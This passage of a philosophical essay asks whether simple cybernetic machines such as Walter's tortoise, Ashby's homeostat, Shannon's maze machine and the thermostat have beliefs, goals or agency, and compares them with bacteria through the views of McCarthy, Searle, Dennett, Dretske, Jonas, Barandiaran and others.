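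The viewers could use mental words without believing that cardboard has feelings. Heider and Simmel used some human terms in their own summary of the plot because they thought a purely geometrical description would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Mental words are a short way to describe how several things move relative to one another. If people use them this readily for cardboard, a crowd calling a tortoise temperamental is very weak evidence about the tortoise.

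### Braitenberg's vehicles

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point with imaginary machines whose wiring the reader knows in advance. One of the simplest has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. The only choice is whether to connect each sensor to the motor on its own side or the opposite side.

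Suppose each wheel's speed equals the reading it receives, and a lamp ahead and to the left makes the left sensor read 6 and the right sensor read 4.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | 6 | 4 | Turns right, away from the lamp | Fear |
| Crossed | 4 | 6 | Turns left, toward the lamp | Aggression |

The crossed vehicle receives more light as it approaches the lamp, so it speeds up and hits it. The same-side vehicle drives away quickly and slows down in the dark, where it therefore spends most of its time. But according to notes from the University of Sussex, this vehicle may run into the lamp it supposedly fears if the lamp is directly ahead. Both sensors then have the same reading, so the wheels turn equally fast and the vehicle accelerates straight ahead.

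Braitenberg expected readers to be tempted by psychological language, even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". He drew a general "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from this. As *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains it, guessing a mechanism from its behaviour is much harder than inventing one that produces it.

A third vehicle shows why. Its wires are crossed, but light slows its motors, so each wheel runs at 10 minus the reading of the opposite sensor. With the lamp in the same place, the left wheel runs at 10 − 4 = 6 and the right at 10 − 6 = 4. At that moment it moves exactly like the fearful vehicle. But a vehicle with this wiring lingers near lamps and then drifts off to others. In a review of the book, Shalizi describes this as affection with "a wandering eye". An observer has to change something to tell the two vehicles apart. If the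 lamp moves closer and the readings rise to 8 and 6, the fearful vehicle's wheels speed up to 8 and 6, while the other vehicle's slow to 4 and 2.

Even the inventor of a mechanism can't always easily predict everything it will do. Braitenberg introduced his vehicles in 32 pages. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* describes a later book that takes 250 pages to work out the paths such vehicles can follow. This supports Pickering's remark about having to run the machine.

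Shalizi also finds the law encouraging, because if it is easy to design something that behaves like an animal, nature's way of doing it may not be hopelessly complicated either. That is possible, but the third vehicle suggests caution, since a simple design can match an animal's movement without working as the animal does. Walter had explored the same subject thirty years before Braitenberg, but The Bactra Review's *Vehicles* notes that Walter's *The Living Brain* is missing from Braitenberg's references.

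### Two opposite lessons

People have drawn two opposite lessons from machines like these. One is that simple machines have a little mind. Walter leaned this way when he said that if an animal did what the tortoise did at a mirror, a biologist would credit it with self-recognition. Nahum reads the tortoises as an argument that people, too, are made of something like switches and wires. The other lesson, Loeb's, is that a moth's following a light is poor evidence of sensation, because a box of relays can do it.

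Both lessons assume that if an animal and a machine behave alike, we should say the same about their minds. This doesn't settle whether to credit the machine with a little feeling or to doubt that the moth has any. That depends on whether one starts out sure that the moth feels something or sure that the machine feels nothing. It is also reasonable to reject the assumption and judge the moth and the machine differently because of what is inside them, since two of Braitenberg's vehicles can move identically for different reasons.

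The second lesson is the stronger of the two, provided that the machine has no mind. Seeing the wiring doesn't prove that it has none, though it convinces most people. In June 1950 Donald MacKay explained the elementary operations of computers to radio listeners to show that computers only appear to think. Jones objects that nobody knew whether a similar account of the brain's elementary operations would have revealed any thinking there either. The word "fear" sounds silly once we know about Braitenberg's two wires, but it might sound just as silly beside a complete wiring diagram of a frightened moth or person.

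The second lesson also applies only to behaviour that a machine has reproduced, so the electric dog, which follows lights, has no bearing on the many other things animals do. As engineers reproduce more animal behaviour, someone who accepts this lesson will have to discount more of the behaviour that once seemed to show that animals have minds, or else name some other kind of evidence. A third option is to say that mental terms are justified wherever they help to predict what a system will do, which is the idea behind Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

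## Does a goal-seeking machine have beliefs and desires?

In 1950 Taylor replied to the cyberneticians that purpose depends on an agent's beliefs and desires, which need not be conscious. If a thermostat has beliefs and desires of that kind, his objection to calling it purposeful fails. From the late 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether a thermostat has them. Some asked whether mental terms help people predict or repair the machine, while others wanted to find something inside it that would make those terms true.

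### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what the ascription involves and partly, he admitted, to provoke.

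John McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, whether about who won the battle of Waterloo or even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't need the concept "too cold" either, because those words belong to the language of the person describing it.

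Anyone can write a list of beliefs for anything, so McCarthy set out criteria for a good list. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change with what the machine observes, and fit its goals, so that it does what it believes will achieve them. If two lists explain the behaviour equally well, the shorter is better. A stone has no beliefs, because an empty list explains everything it does. Complexity does not by itself give a machine beliefs, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals for it.

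McCarthy compared choosing a list of beliefs for a machine to solving a cipher, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behavior is so simple that, like a very short message, it can fit more than one list. He offered a second list for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and could not say which list was better.

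McCarthy also talked this way about the heating in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't". Describing the possible faults this way helped him work out where to look, and would have done so however each thermostat measured temperature.

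### Searle's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is never enough for a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, and understands none of it. On McCarthy's thermostat, however, Searle openly declined to give an argument. He asserted that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that any theory that denies this is false.

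Searle argued that a science of the mind should be able to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers, which is impossible if all of them count as having beliefs. He also argued that the difference must lie in the systems themselves, since otherwise any observer could decide that hurricanes have minds and people do not. He thought people say a door "knows" when to open because they regard tools as extensions of their own purposes. Real beliefs can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he asked readers to think hard about what it would take for a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, to have one.

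Searle exaggerated McCarthy's position by extending it to telephones and light switches. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machines. He thought it was right to do so only when it best expresses what someone knows about a system, such as when telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into turning off the furnace. He compared including thermostats to including 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody would invent numbers just to count sets that small, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

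So McCarthy could distinguish a thermostat from a telephone, but he could not identify a difference in kind between a thermostat and a person, and did not think there had to be one. Searle could not establish that difference by asserting it, since its existence was the point in dispute. But he was right that three beliefs that a machine can neither doubt nor combine are very unlike a person's.

### Three stances

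Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but we need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do if it is filled with liquid helium.

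Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, because attributing them to it adds nothing to our predictions. Without this restriction, everything would seem to qualify. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay. But we already knew that it would not move, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

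Dennett's intentional stance also seems to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps it has beliefs only for people who know less about how it works. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth would likewise not need to treat people as believers. Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. His Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

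The appeal to real patterns works well for stockbrokers, because they can place the same order in so many ways. The pattern in a thermostat is just as real, but there is very little of it. Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. It has no concept of heat, so at most it believes that something is too much one way or the other. Someone could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and its states would then concern water levels or speeds. If engineers gave it a way to see occupants shiver, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other uses, and its states would become more definitely about the warmth of this room. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

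Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but thinks that thermostats are too simple to count as having beliefs. He attributes beliefs only where doing so unites events that no simpler explanation unites. If a sea creature waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a single link between stimulus and response explains the behavior. If an animal runs, climbs or swims in response to different clues, and these episodes have in common only that they tend to get it food, then it makes sense to say that it wants food and thinks it can get some. Bennett's condition explains why many people find it wrong to credit a thermostat with beliefs, without assuming that machines can never have any.

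### Dretske and the reflected candle

Fred Dretske looked for belief in a system's internal states. Some of these states indicate things, as smoke indicates fire, but this kind of indication cannot be false. If a fault in the wiring makes a doorbell ring, the ring indicates only the fault. People still take it to mean that someone has pressed the button because, as Feser (2010) explains, a doorbell's function is to indicate that. A state can be wrong only if it has the function of indicating something.

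People give the doorbell its function. Dretske wanted functions that did not come from people, and found them in biological need and in learning. In Stich's summary, an internal state at first only indicates some condition. Through conditioning, the state comes to cause a movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating the condition becomes its function. The state then represents the condition, and because it also shapes behaviour, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief". If the state occurs when the condition is absent, it misrepresents.

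Walter's tortoise Elsie chased the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen. Whether Elsie mistook the reflection for a lamp depends on what the relay that drove it forward was supposed to indicate. The relay closed whenever moderate light reached the photocell, as it did here, so the relay was not wrong about the light. It was wrong only if its job was to indicate something else, such as the lamp in the hutch. That was one of the jobs Walter had in mind, but then the relay can be wrong only in the way a doorbell can, since it drove the motor because Walter had wired it to, not because of anything that had happened to the tortoise.

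Bennett identifies errors without appealing to a designer's intentions or to evolution. Suppose an animal eats flies whenever it can and sometimes snaps at bits of bark blowing past. If it otherwise ignores bark, there is reason to say that it mistook the bark for a fly. The tortoise's behaviour did not distinguish lamps from reflections in this way, so by his test too it made no mistake.

CORA comes closer to passing Dretske's test. Walter reported that the whistle alone made the trained tortoise swerve after he had taken the stool away. The whistle signal had come to control the steering because it had been paired with bumps. If that gave the signal the function of indicating an obstacle, it misrepresented the situation when the tortoise swerved around nothing. One objection is that CORA would have linked any two signals that regularly occurred together, whether or not the link helped the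 tortoise, whereas an animal's learning usually serves a need.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's theory fails in its attempt to derive representation from correlation and function. Lynne Rudder Baker thought the theory circular, but Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, defends it against that charge.

### Agent or device

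Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and describe a system in two ways. As a device, it follows rules that link inputs to outputs. As an agent, it usually does whatever best serves some goal. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and let *G* be the same for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, then

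probability that it is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

One test compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent descriptions when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, they strongly favoured the device descriptions. The wall result is weaker than it looks, because the only goals considered were the four balloons, so no agent description had the goal of avoiding walls.

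Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat only in words. They treat it as a borderline case because the descriptions "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A small example with invented readings gives the same result. Suppose an observer takes ten readings, five cold and five hot, and the thermostat heats at every cold reading and no hot one.

Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, write a thermostat as a table in which the reading alone determines whether the heater is on. The device description therefore has two unknowns, how often the thermostat heats when it is cold and how often when it is hot. If every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the average probability of five identical responses in a row is 1/6. For both readings together,

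*D* = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.028.

For the agent description, suppose there are three possible goals, each equally likely: to keep the room near the setting, to make it as hot as possible, or to make it as cold as possible. The agent takes the best action for its goal with some unknown reliability. All ten actions suit the first goal, which gives an average probability of 1/11. Only five of the ten suit each of the others, which gives 1/2,772 each. So

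*G* = (1/11 + 1/2,772 + 1/2,772) / 3, or about 0.031,

and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.028), or about 52 per cent.

That figure changes easily with the number of readings and the descriptions compared. With a hundred readings, half of them cold, it rises to about 90 per cent, although the thermostat behaves as before. It rises because the agent description has one reliability to learn, while the device description has two frequencies. A device description with a single reliability would predict as well as the agent description. Adding seven more goals that fit as badly as the last two lowers the ten-reading figure to about 25 per cent. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective for this reason. Dennett is right that the success of a prediction is an objective fact, but here the answer also depends on which descriptions the observer compares.

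### Measures since 2018

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues count as an agent any system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify on its own, because if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep cooling a cold room. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A thermostat that never errs gets the highest score possible for a system with two options, because the measure compares the goal only with random choice, not with a description of how the device works.

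Others define agency by a system's internal workings. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the best one. They deliberately exclude thermostats, but accept that other fields may need a looser concept. In support, they cite a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. If so, success at hard enough tasks can be good evidence that a system contains such a model, but finding a lamp in a room is too easy to count.

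### The verdicts on three machines

Most of these writers used other examples, so the table applies their tests to the machines of the 1940s and 1950s.

| View | Tortoise | Homeostat | Shannon's maze machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A few beliefs about light and obstacles, and a goal of moderate light | A belief that a needle is out of range, and a goal of bringing it back | A belief about the way out of each square, and a goal of reaching the terminal |
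| Searle | No beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| Dennett | A believer only in a minimal sense | Even more minimal | Still minimal, but with more to predict |
| Bennett | Fails, since each stimulus has a fixed response | Fails, since one signal starts every change | Comes closest, since its response to a square depends on experience |
| Dretske | Can be wrong only about what Walter meant it to indicate | Keeps wiring that works, but not because the wiring indicates anything | Its records can be out of date, but Shannon gave them their job |
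| Orseau and colleagues | Close, and dependent on the goals compared | More like an agent each time it recovers from a reversed connection | More like a device while exploring, and like an agent on the way back to the goal |

Searle's Chinese room argument is about programs, and neither the tortoise nor the homeostat ran one. His verdict on these machines therefore rests on his claim that thermostats don't have beliefs, which he asserts without argument.

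The homeostat does worst on Dennett's view because its states are about so little. Ashby showed on paper that the same system would seek a different value if it had a different converter. But the homeostat does best on Kenton's test because, unlike the tortoise, it changed its own connections after Ashby reversed one of them.

Describing a machine as having beliefs is most useful for the maze machine, because spectators could not see its relays. When Shannon moved a barrier and the finger began going round in a loop, they could have explained the problem and predicted the finger's next moves by saying "it still believes the old way is open." The belief would have been a narrow one. The machine's record of the finger's last exit from each square was still correct, and was wrong only as a guide to the terminal, the purpose Shannon had built it for.

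## What makes a goal the system's own

Shannon chose where to put the terminal in his maze, and a householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the purposes of feedback machines always come from outside in this way. He said that a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own output by feedback, carries out a purpose without having one, because nothing is at stake for it. An organism does have something at stake, because it must keep acting to exist.

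### Jonas and the torpedo

Sachs (2023) explains in *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas objected to the claim that feedback accounts for the purposes of animals and people, though not to cybernetics as engineering. Jonas took the claim seriously because, if true, it would have made cybernetics the first unified account of matter and mind since Aristotle's.

Jonas asked readers to imagine a person steering a torpedo toward a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is only an instrument. He then imagined replacing the pilot with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. The regulator is one more mechanical part, and Jonas saw no reason to think that it had a purpose or that the whole torpedo had acquired one.

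Rosenblueth and Wiener had made the same substitution with the driver of their pursuing car. But they asked only about the car's behaviour, whereas Jonas asked who stood to gain or lose by it, so one can agree with both.

Jonas thought that cybernetics lacked a concept of need. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an animal constantly replaces the matter it is made of. The animal therefore does not depend on any particular matter, but it will die if it stops taking in more. Jonas called this combination of independence and dependence "needful freedom".

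He also held that science could not discover it. A being that knew all of physics and nothing else would see particles passing through a region of space, and would have no reason to pick out an individual there. He thought people can pick one out because they are living bodies themselves.

Sachs accepts the complaint about need but thinks biology can explain it. He relies on a recent approach that looks for a kind of circle that feedback machines lack. For example, an enzyme steers a chemical reaction without being used up. But enzymes decay, and the cell has to build new ones using other enzymes, which it also has to replace. The structures that direct the cell's chemistry therefore maintain one another, as long as matter and energy keep coming in from outside. A thermostat's feedback loop carries a signal but does not rebuild the thermostat.

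### Whether a battery can stand in for need

A cybernetician can reply that machines have needs too, since a battery runs down and an essential variable must stay within limits. Šekrst (2026) defends Ashby along these lines in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*. Critics had objected that the 1943 article reduced purpose to outward behaviour and left out internal norms. Šekrst answers that Ashby's essential variables are internal, and that the system reorganises itself when they leave their limits, whatever is happening outside it. On this view, a norm is any such limit, however the system came to have it.

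By that definition, the homeostat had norms, because a needle 45 degrees from the centre set off its uniselector. But if Ashby had wired the relays the other way, so that the uniselectors stepped while the needles were near the centre and rested while they were far out, the machine would have searched for settings that drove the needles outward and held them there. It would have run just as well and lasted just as long, whereas a kitten whose body sought a blood sugar level of zero would die.

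The homeostat would have come closer to having a need if Ashby had added a fuse that destroyed its valves whenever a needle stayed outside its limits for a minute. Stepping to new settings would then have protected the machine. But Ashby would still have chosen the danger to suit the limits. The kitten's need for sugar comes from its own body, which runs on the food it hunts.

The tortoise is a better case, because its battery powered the movements that were supposed to recharge it. There is no good evidence that Walter's scheme ever worked, but if it had, the tortoise's ability to keep moving would have depended on its own movements.

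The tortoise would not have had to act to go on existing, because someone could leave it on a shelf for a year with a flat battery, fit a new one and have the same tortoise. That seems to support Jonas, but some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years and then revive, so the ability to stop and start again does not show that nothing is at stake for a system. A more reliable difference is how much of itself the system maintains by acting. The tortoise's trips to the hutch could have restored only its charge, whereas a bacterium's activity maintains nearly all of its parts. This makes need a matter of degree, which helps the cyberneticians' case but puts their machines very low on the scale.

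### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed that an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own. They tested the conditions on familiar cases.

- **Gas in a container** fails all three, since only the container holds it together.
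- **A cell that water enters by osmosis** is an individual, and the water may do it good, but the cell is not what drives the water in.
- **A person with the tremors of Parkinson's disease** is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors do not follow any norm of the person's.
- **A kitten that its mother is warming** has a norm, because its temperature must stay within limits, but the mother is the one acting.
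- **A bacterium swimming toward food** meets all three.

The individuality condition rules out systems that exist only because an observer groups things together. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" because someone finds it useful to treat them as one. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some individuals must distinguish themselves, and that organisms do so by continually rebuilding themselves and their boundaries.

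The second condition is harder to state. An agent does not always supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor does it always have more influence than its surroundings. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one move in almost the same way once they are in the air, and gravity governs both. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how they affect each other. Then

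rate of change of *S* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*
rate of change of *E* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*
change in *p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time,

where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*. The first two equations are symmetrical, but in the third the system alters the terms of the interaction, as the diver does by leaving solid ground.

The homeostat fits these equations well. If we treat some of its units as the system and the others as the environment, *p* is a uniselector setting, which changes when the needles go out of range. But an observer who includes the uniselectors among the variables sees one machine following one law, with no separate *p*. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The modeller often chooses what counts as a changed condition and what counts as another variable.

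They then describe a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, so any of them would die out if separated from the rest. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of these processes. The processes could be chemical, but they could also be patterns of brain activity or habits, so a system need not be alive to be an agent.

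Read literally, the definition comes close to including the tortoise. In a working recharge cycle, the current, the movement and the charging would each have depended on the others, and the weakening battery would have changed the tortoise's response to light in a way that kept all three going. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside, but once a machine's activity depends on satisfying a norm, it is less clear that the norm is only the designer's.

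### Staying alive and regulating the conditions for it

Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, finds a puzzle in Ashby's idea of an essential variable. An organism should die when an essential variable leaves its limits, and then nothing is left to adapt. But if the organism survives, it is not obvious why the variable counts as essential. He traces the puzzle to equating adaptation with staying alive.

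In an invented example, two cells each hold ten units of sugar, burn one unit a minute and die when they have none left. The first drifts, and after eight minutes a current carries it into a patch of sugar. The second starts to swim when its store begins to fall, and reaches the patch in the same time. Ignoring the sugar burned by swimming, both survive with two units left. But only the second responded to the danger. With a full store it would not have started to swim, while the first would have drifted just the same.

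Di Paolo calls this second capacity adaptivity. He describes an action as an event in which the system detects that things are getting worse, starts a response, reverses the trend and then ends the response. All of this has to happen while the system is still alive, so it needs a warning limit inside the lethal one. Ashby's theory allows for both limits, because a step-function can jump when a variable gets close to its limit. The homeostat had a warning limit at 45 degrees but no lethal limit beyond it.

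Di Paolo also built this kind of regulation into a light-seeking robot. Its artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity became too high or too low. He used simulated evolution to select robots that approached light while staying internally stable. When he swapped the left and right sensors of such a robot, it became unstable, its connections began to change, and eventually it approached light again.

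The rule for changing connections did not refer to light. The robot presumably recovered because selection had linked stability to approaching light. Unlike the tortoise, it regulated a condition of its own activity, but Di Paolo had chosen both the range of activity and the test for selecting robots.

### How a bacterium finds food

Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed in 2006 that the simplest form of cognition is sensorimotor coordination. Šekrst explains that they used it to distinguish cognition from metabolism. A cell that only digests what reaches it has metabolism. A cell that also moves in response to what it senses, and so changes what it senses next, has minimal cognition as well. Their example was chemotaxis in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that moves up or down chemical gradients.

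*E. coli* swims by turning the long filaments on its surface, called flagella. Turning them one way moves it in a fairly straight line, while turning them the other way makes it tumble and end up pointing in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. A fast pathway carries the current signal from its receptors to the flagella. A slower process adds or removes small chemical tags on the receptors, called methyl groups, which adjusts the receptors' sensitivity to match the concentration a few seconds earlier.

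Suppose the food concentration is 12 and the receptors have adjusted to 11. The difference is +1, so the bacterium tumbles less often and its run lasts longer. If the concentration stays at 100, the receptors adjust to 100, the difference is zero, and the bacterium tumbles at its usual rate even though there is much more food.

A small bias toward longer runs in the direction of food is enough to bring a bacterium closer to it. Suppose the bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second and sets off equally often in each direction. If runs toward the food last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second, an average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. It therefore gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, which is a fifth of its swimming speed.

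Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own position. It detects only rising and falling concentrations, and only an observer sees where it is. The tortoise is similarly limited, and the bacterium's random changes of direction resemble the homeostat's random changes of setting. The way the bacterium steers therefore gives little reason to put it in a different class from the machines. The reason to do so is that it uses food to rebuild its receptors, its flagella and the rest of itself.

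But how closely must the steering depend on the rest of the cell? Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of basic metabolism. *Defining Agency* requires the agent to act as a whole, without a separate controller that follows a fixed norm. If the steering pathway worked the same way whether or not the cell could use what it found, the steering would look like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes count as agency.

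### Flames, thermostats and memories

Researchers still disagree about how broad a definition of agency should be. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object to definitions based on persistence or on returning to a preferred state. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do one or the other in some sense, but the norms that govern them have different origins. López-Díaz and Gershenson raise a similar objection to theories that treat agency as staying in expected states, since pendulums and power grids do this too.

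López-Díaz and Gershenson include the 2009 definition among those that are too permissive. A candle flame shows that this is only partly fair. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat, so the flame passes the first half of the definition as a network of processes that sustain one another. The second half requires the system to change its interaction in ways that help to maintain itself. The flame fails this requirement because it does nothing different when the wax runs low. Di Paolo's distinction between staying alive and regulating the conditions for staying alive explains why the flame is excluded.

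Their own proposal adds a requirement. A system becomes an agent when it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures, and that anticipation must come from the system's own organisation.

Adlam and colleagues describe an even wider use of "agent" by the biologist Michael Levin, who has argued that a traumatic memory can count as one because it maintains itself despite a person's attempts to suppress it. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to compare possible actions, which excludes such memories. But this requirement apparently also excludes *E. coli*, which compares two concentrations rather than possible actions, so a definition strict enough to exclude every machine of the 1940s can easily exclude *E. coli* too.

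Šekrst sets a lower threshold, adaptive regulation that incorporates the past, and argues that fungi meet it because they regrow toward places where they previously found food. A bent branch does not meet it, since the bend plays no part in keeping the tree alive. The threshold therefore excludes mere traces of the past without requiring nerves. It does not clearly exclude the homeostat, because the homeostat's settings are traces that help keep its essential variables in range. Excluding it may depend on whether it matters who chose that range.

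### Five systems compared

The table takes each condition separately, although Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition for the other two of theirs.

| System | Marks itself off as an individual | Is the source of the interaction | Has its own norm | Regulates the conditions of its survival | Coordinates sensing and movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, people decide whether the furnace is part of it | Barely, since it switches the heating but never changes its rule | No, the householder picks the temperature | No, a cold room does it no harm | No, its action changes what it senses, but it does not move about |
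| Tortoise | No, Walter made and repaired its parts | Yes, it drives itself, and contact suspends its response to light | No, its wiring fixes the brightness it approaches | Not as far as anyone recorded, though recharging would have come close | Yes, each movement changes the light that guides the next |
| Homeostat | No, Ashby decided which units belonged to it | Yes, it changes its own connections | No, Ashby chose the limit | Only in form, since nothing lethal lies beyond the limit | No, its needles move, but it stays where it is |
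| Maze machine | No, Shannon assembled it, and it maintains none of its parts | Yes, it moves the finger and changes its own records | No, Shannon placed the terminal | No, it loses nothing if it never arrives | Yes, each contact with a barrier changes the next move |
| Bacterium | Yes, it builds its own membrane and enzymes | Yes, it powers its flagella and changes how often it tumbles | Yes, its metabolism can continue only under certain conditions | Yes, it moves toward food before it starves | Yes, swimming changes the concentration that guides it |

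The machines do best in the columns about interaction, where Walter, Ashby and Shannon put their effort. They fail the individuality and norm columns for much the same reason: none of them makes or maintains itself. Someone who does not already think self-maintenance matters will therefore see one objection counted twice. Barandiaran and colleagues derived their conditions from ordinary judgements about what counts as acting, and they do not expect their definition of agency to fit every legitimate use of the word.

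### Norms from selection and norms from designers

The bacterium seeks sugar because it inherited the receptors of ancestors that swam toward sugar and left more descendants, not because it chose to. A critic can therefore say that if the tortoise's norm was not its own because it came from Walter's wiring, the bacterium's norm is not its own either, because it came from natural selection.

Natural selection, unlike Walter, has no intentions and so cannot own the bacterium's goal. It doesn't follow that the goal is the bacterium's own, since a river's course belongs to nobody else either and is still not the river's goal.

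A better reply separates the origin of a mechanism from what makes its results count as success or failure. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but suppose that chemists assembled an exact copy of *E. coli*. It would have designers and no history of selection, yet it would still starve without food, whether or not the chemists cared if it ate. By contrast, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees starts wasting fuel once the householder decides that 15 is warm enough, although nothing about the thermostat has changed.

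I find this a good reply, but it means that having a designer cannot disqualify a machine.

The tortoise's goals are less its own than those of the chemists' bacterium because so little of the tortoise depends on what it does, not because Walter designed it. If a machine had to rebuild its own valves, motors and shell to keep from falling apart, its goals would be as much its own as the bacterium's.

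Behaviour that selection favours even though it reduces survival is harder to explain. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies soon afterwards. If its norms come only from what keeps it alive, the journey is a failure, yet few animal behaviours look more goal-directed. If the norm comes from reproduction, selection seems to be its source after all, since a salmon does not need offspring to stay alive.

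Barandiaran and colleagues may be able to account for the salmon's migration, because they allow norms that come from habits or brain activity as well as from metabolism. They would have to show that the migration maintains some such process in the salmon. But allowing more kinds of self-maintaining process to supply norms makes it harder to exclude Levin's traumatic memory.

Even where survival supplies the norm, the fact that a cell will fall apart without food doesn't show that falling apart is bad for the cell. A candle flame goes out without wax, and nobody thinks this is bad for the flame. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how the philosophers who followed Jonas define value and normativity. "Need" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a condition for continuing, which biologists can identify without asking about minds, or it can mean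 that continuing matters to the system. The circle of enzymes that rebuild one another explains need in the first sense. Jonas meant the second, and he thought that people recognise it in other organisms only because they know it from their own lives.

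## Arguments that minimal agency brings experience with it

If finding food matters to a bacterium, it may also feel something when it finds food. Jonas came close to this view in his later work. Others have reached similar conclusions without premises about life, and some of their arguments would imply that a thermostat has experience too.

### Life and concern

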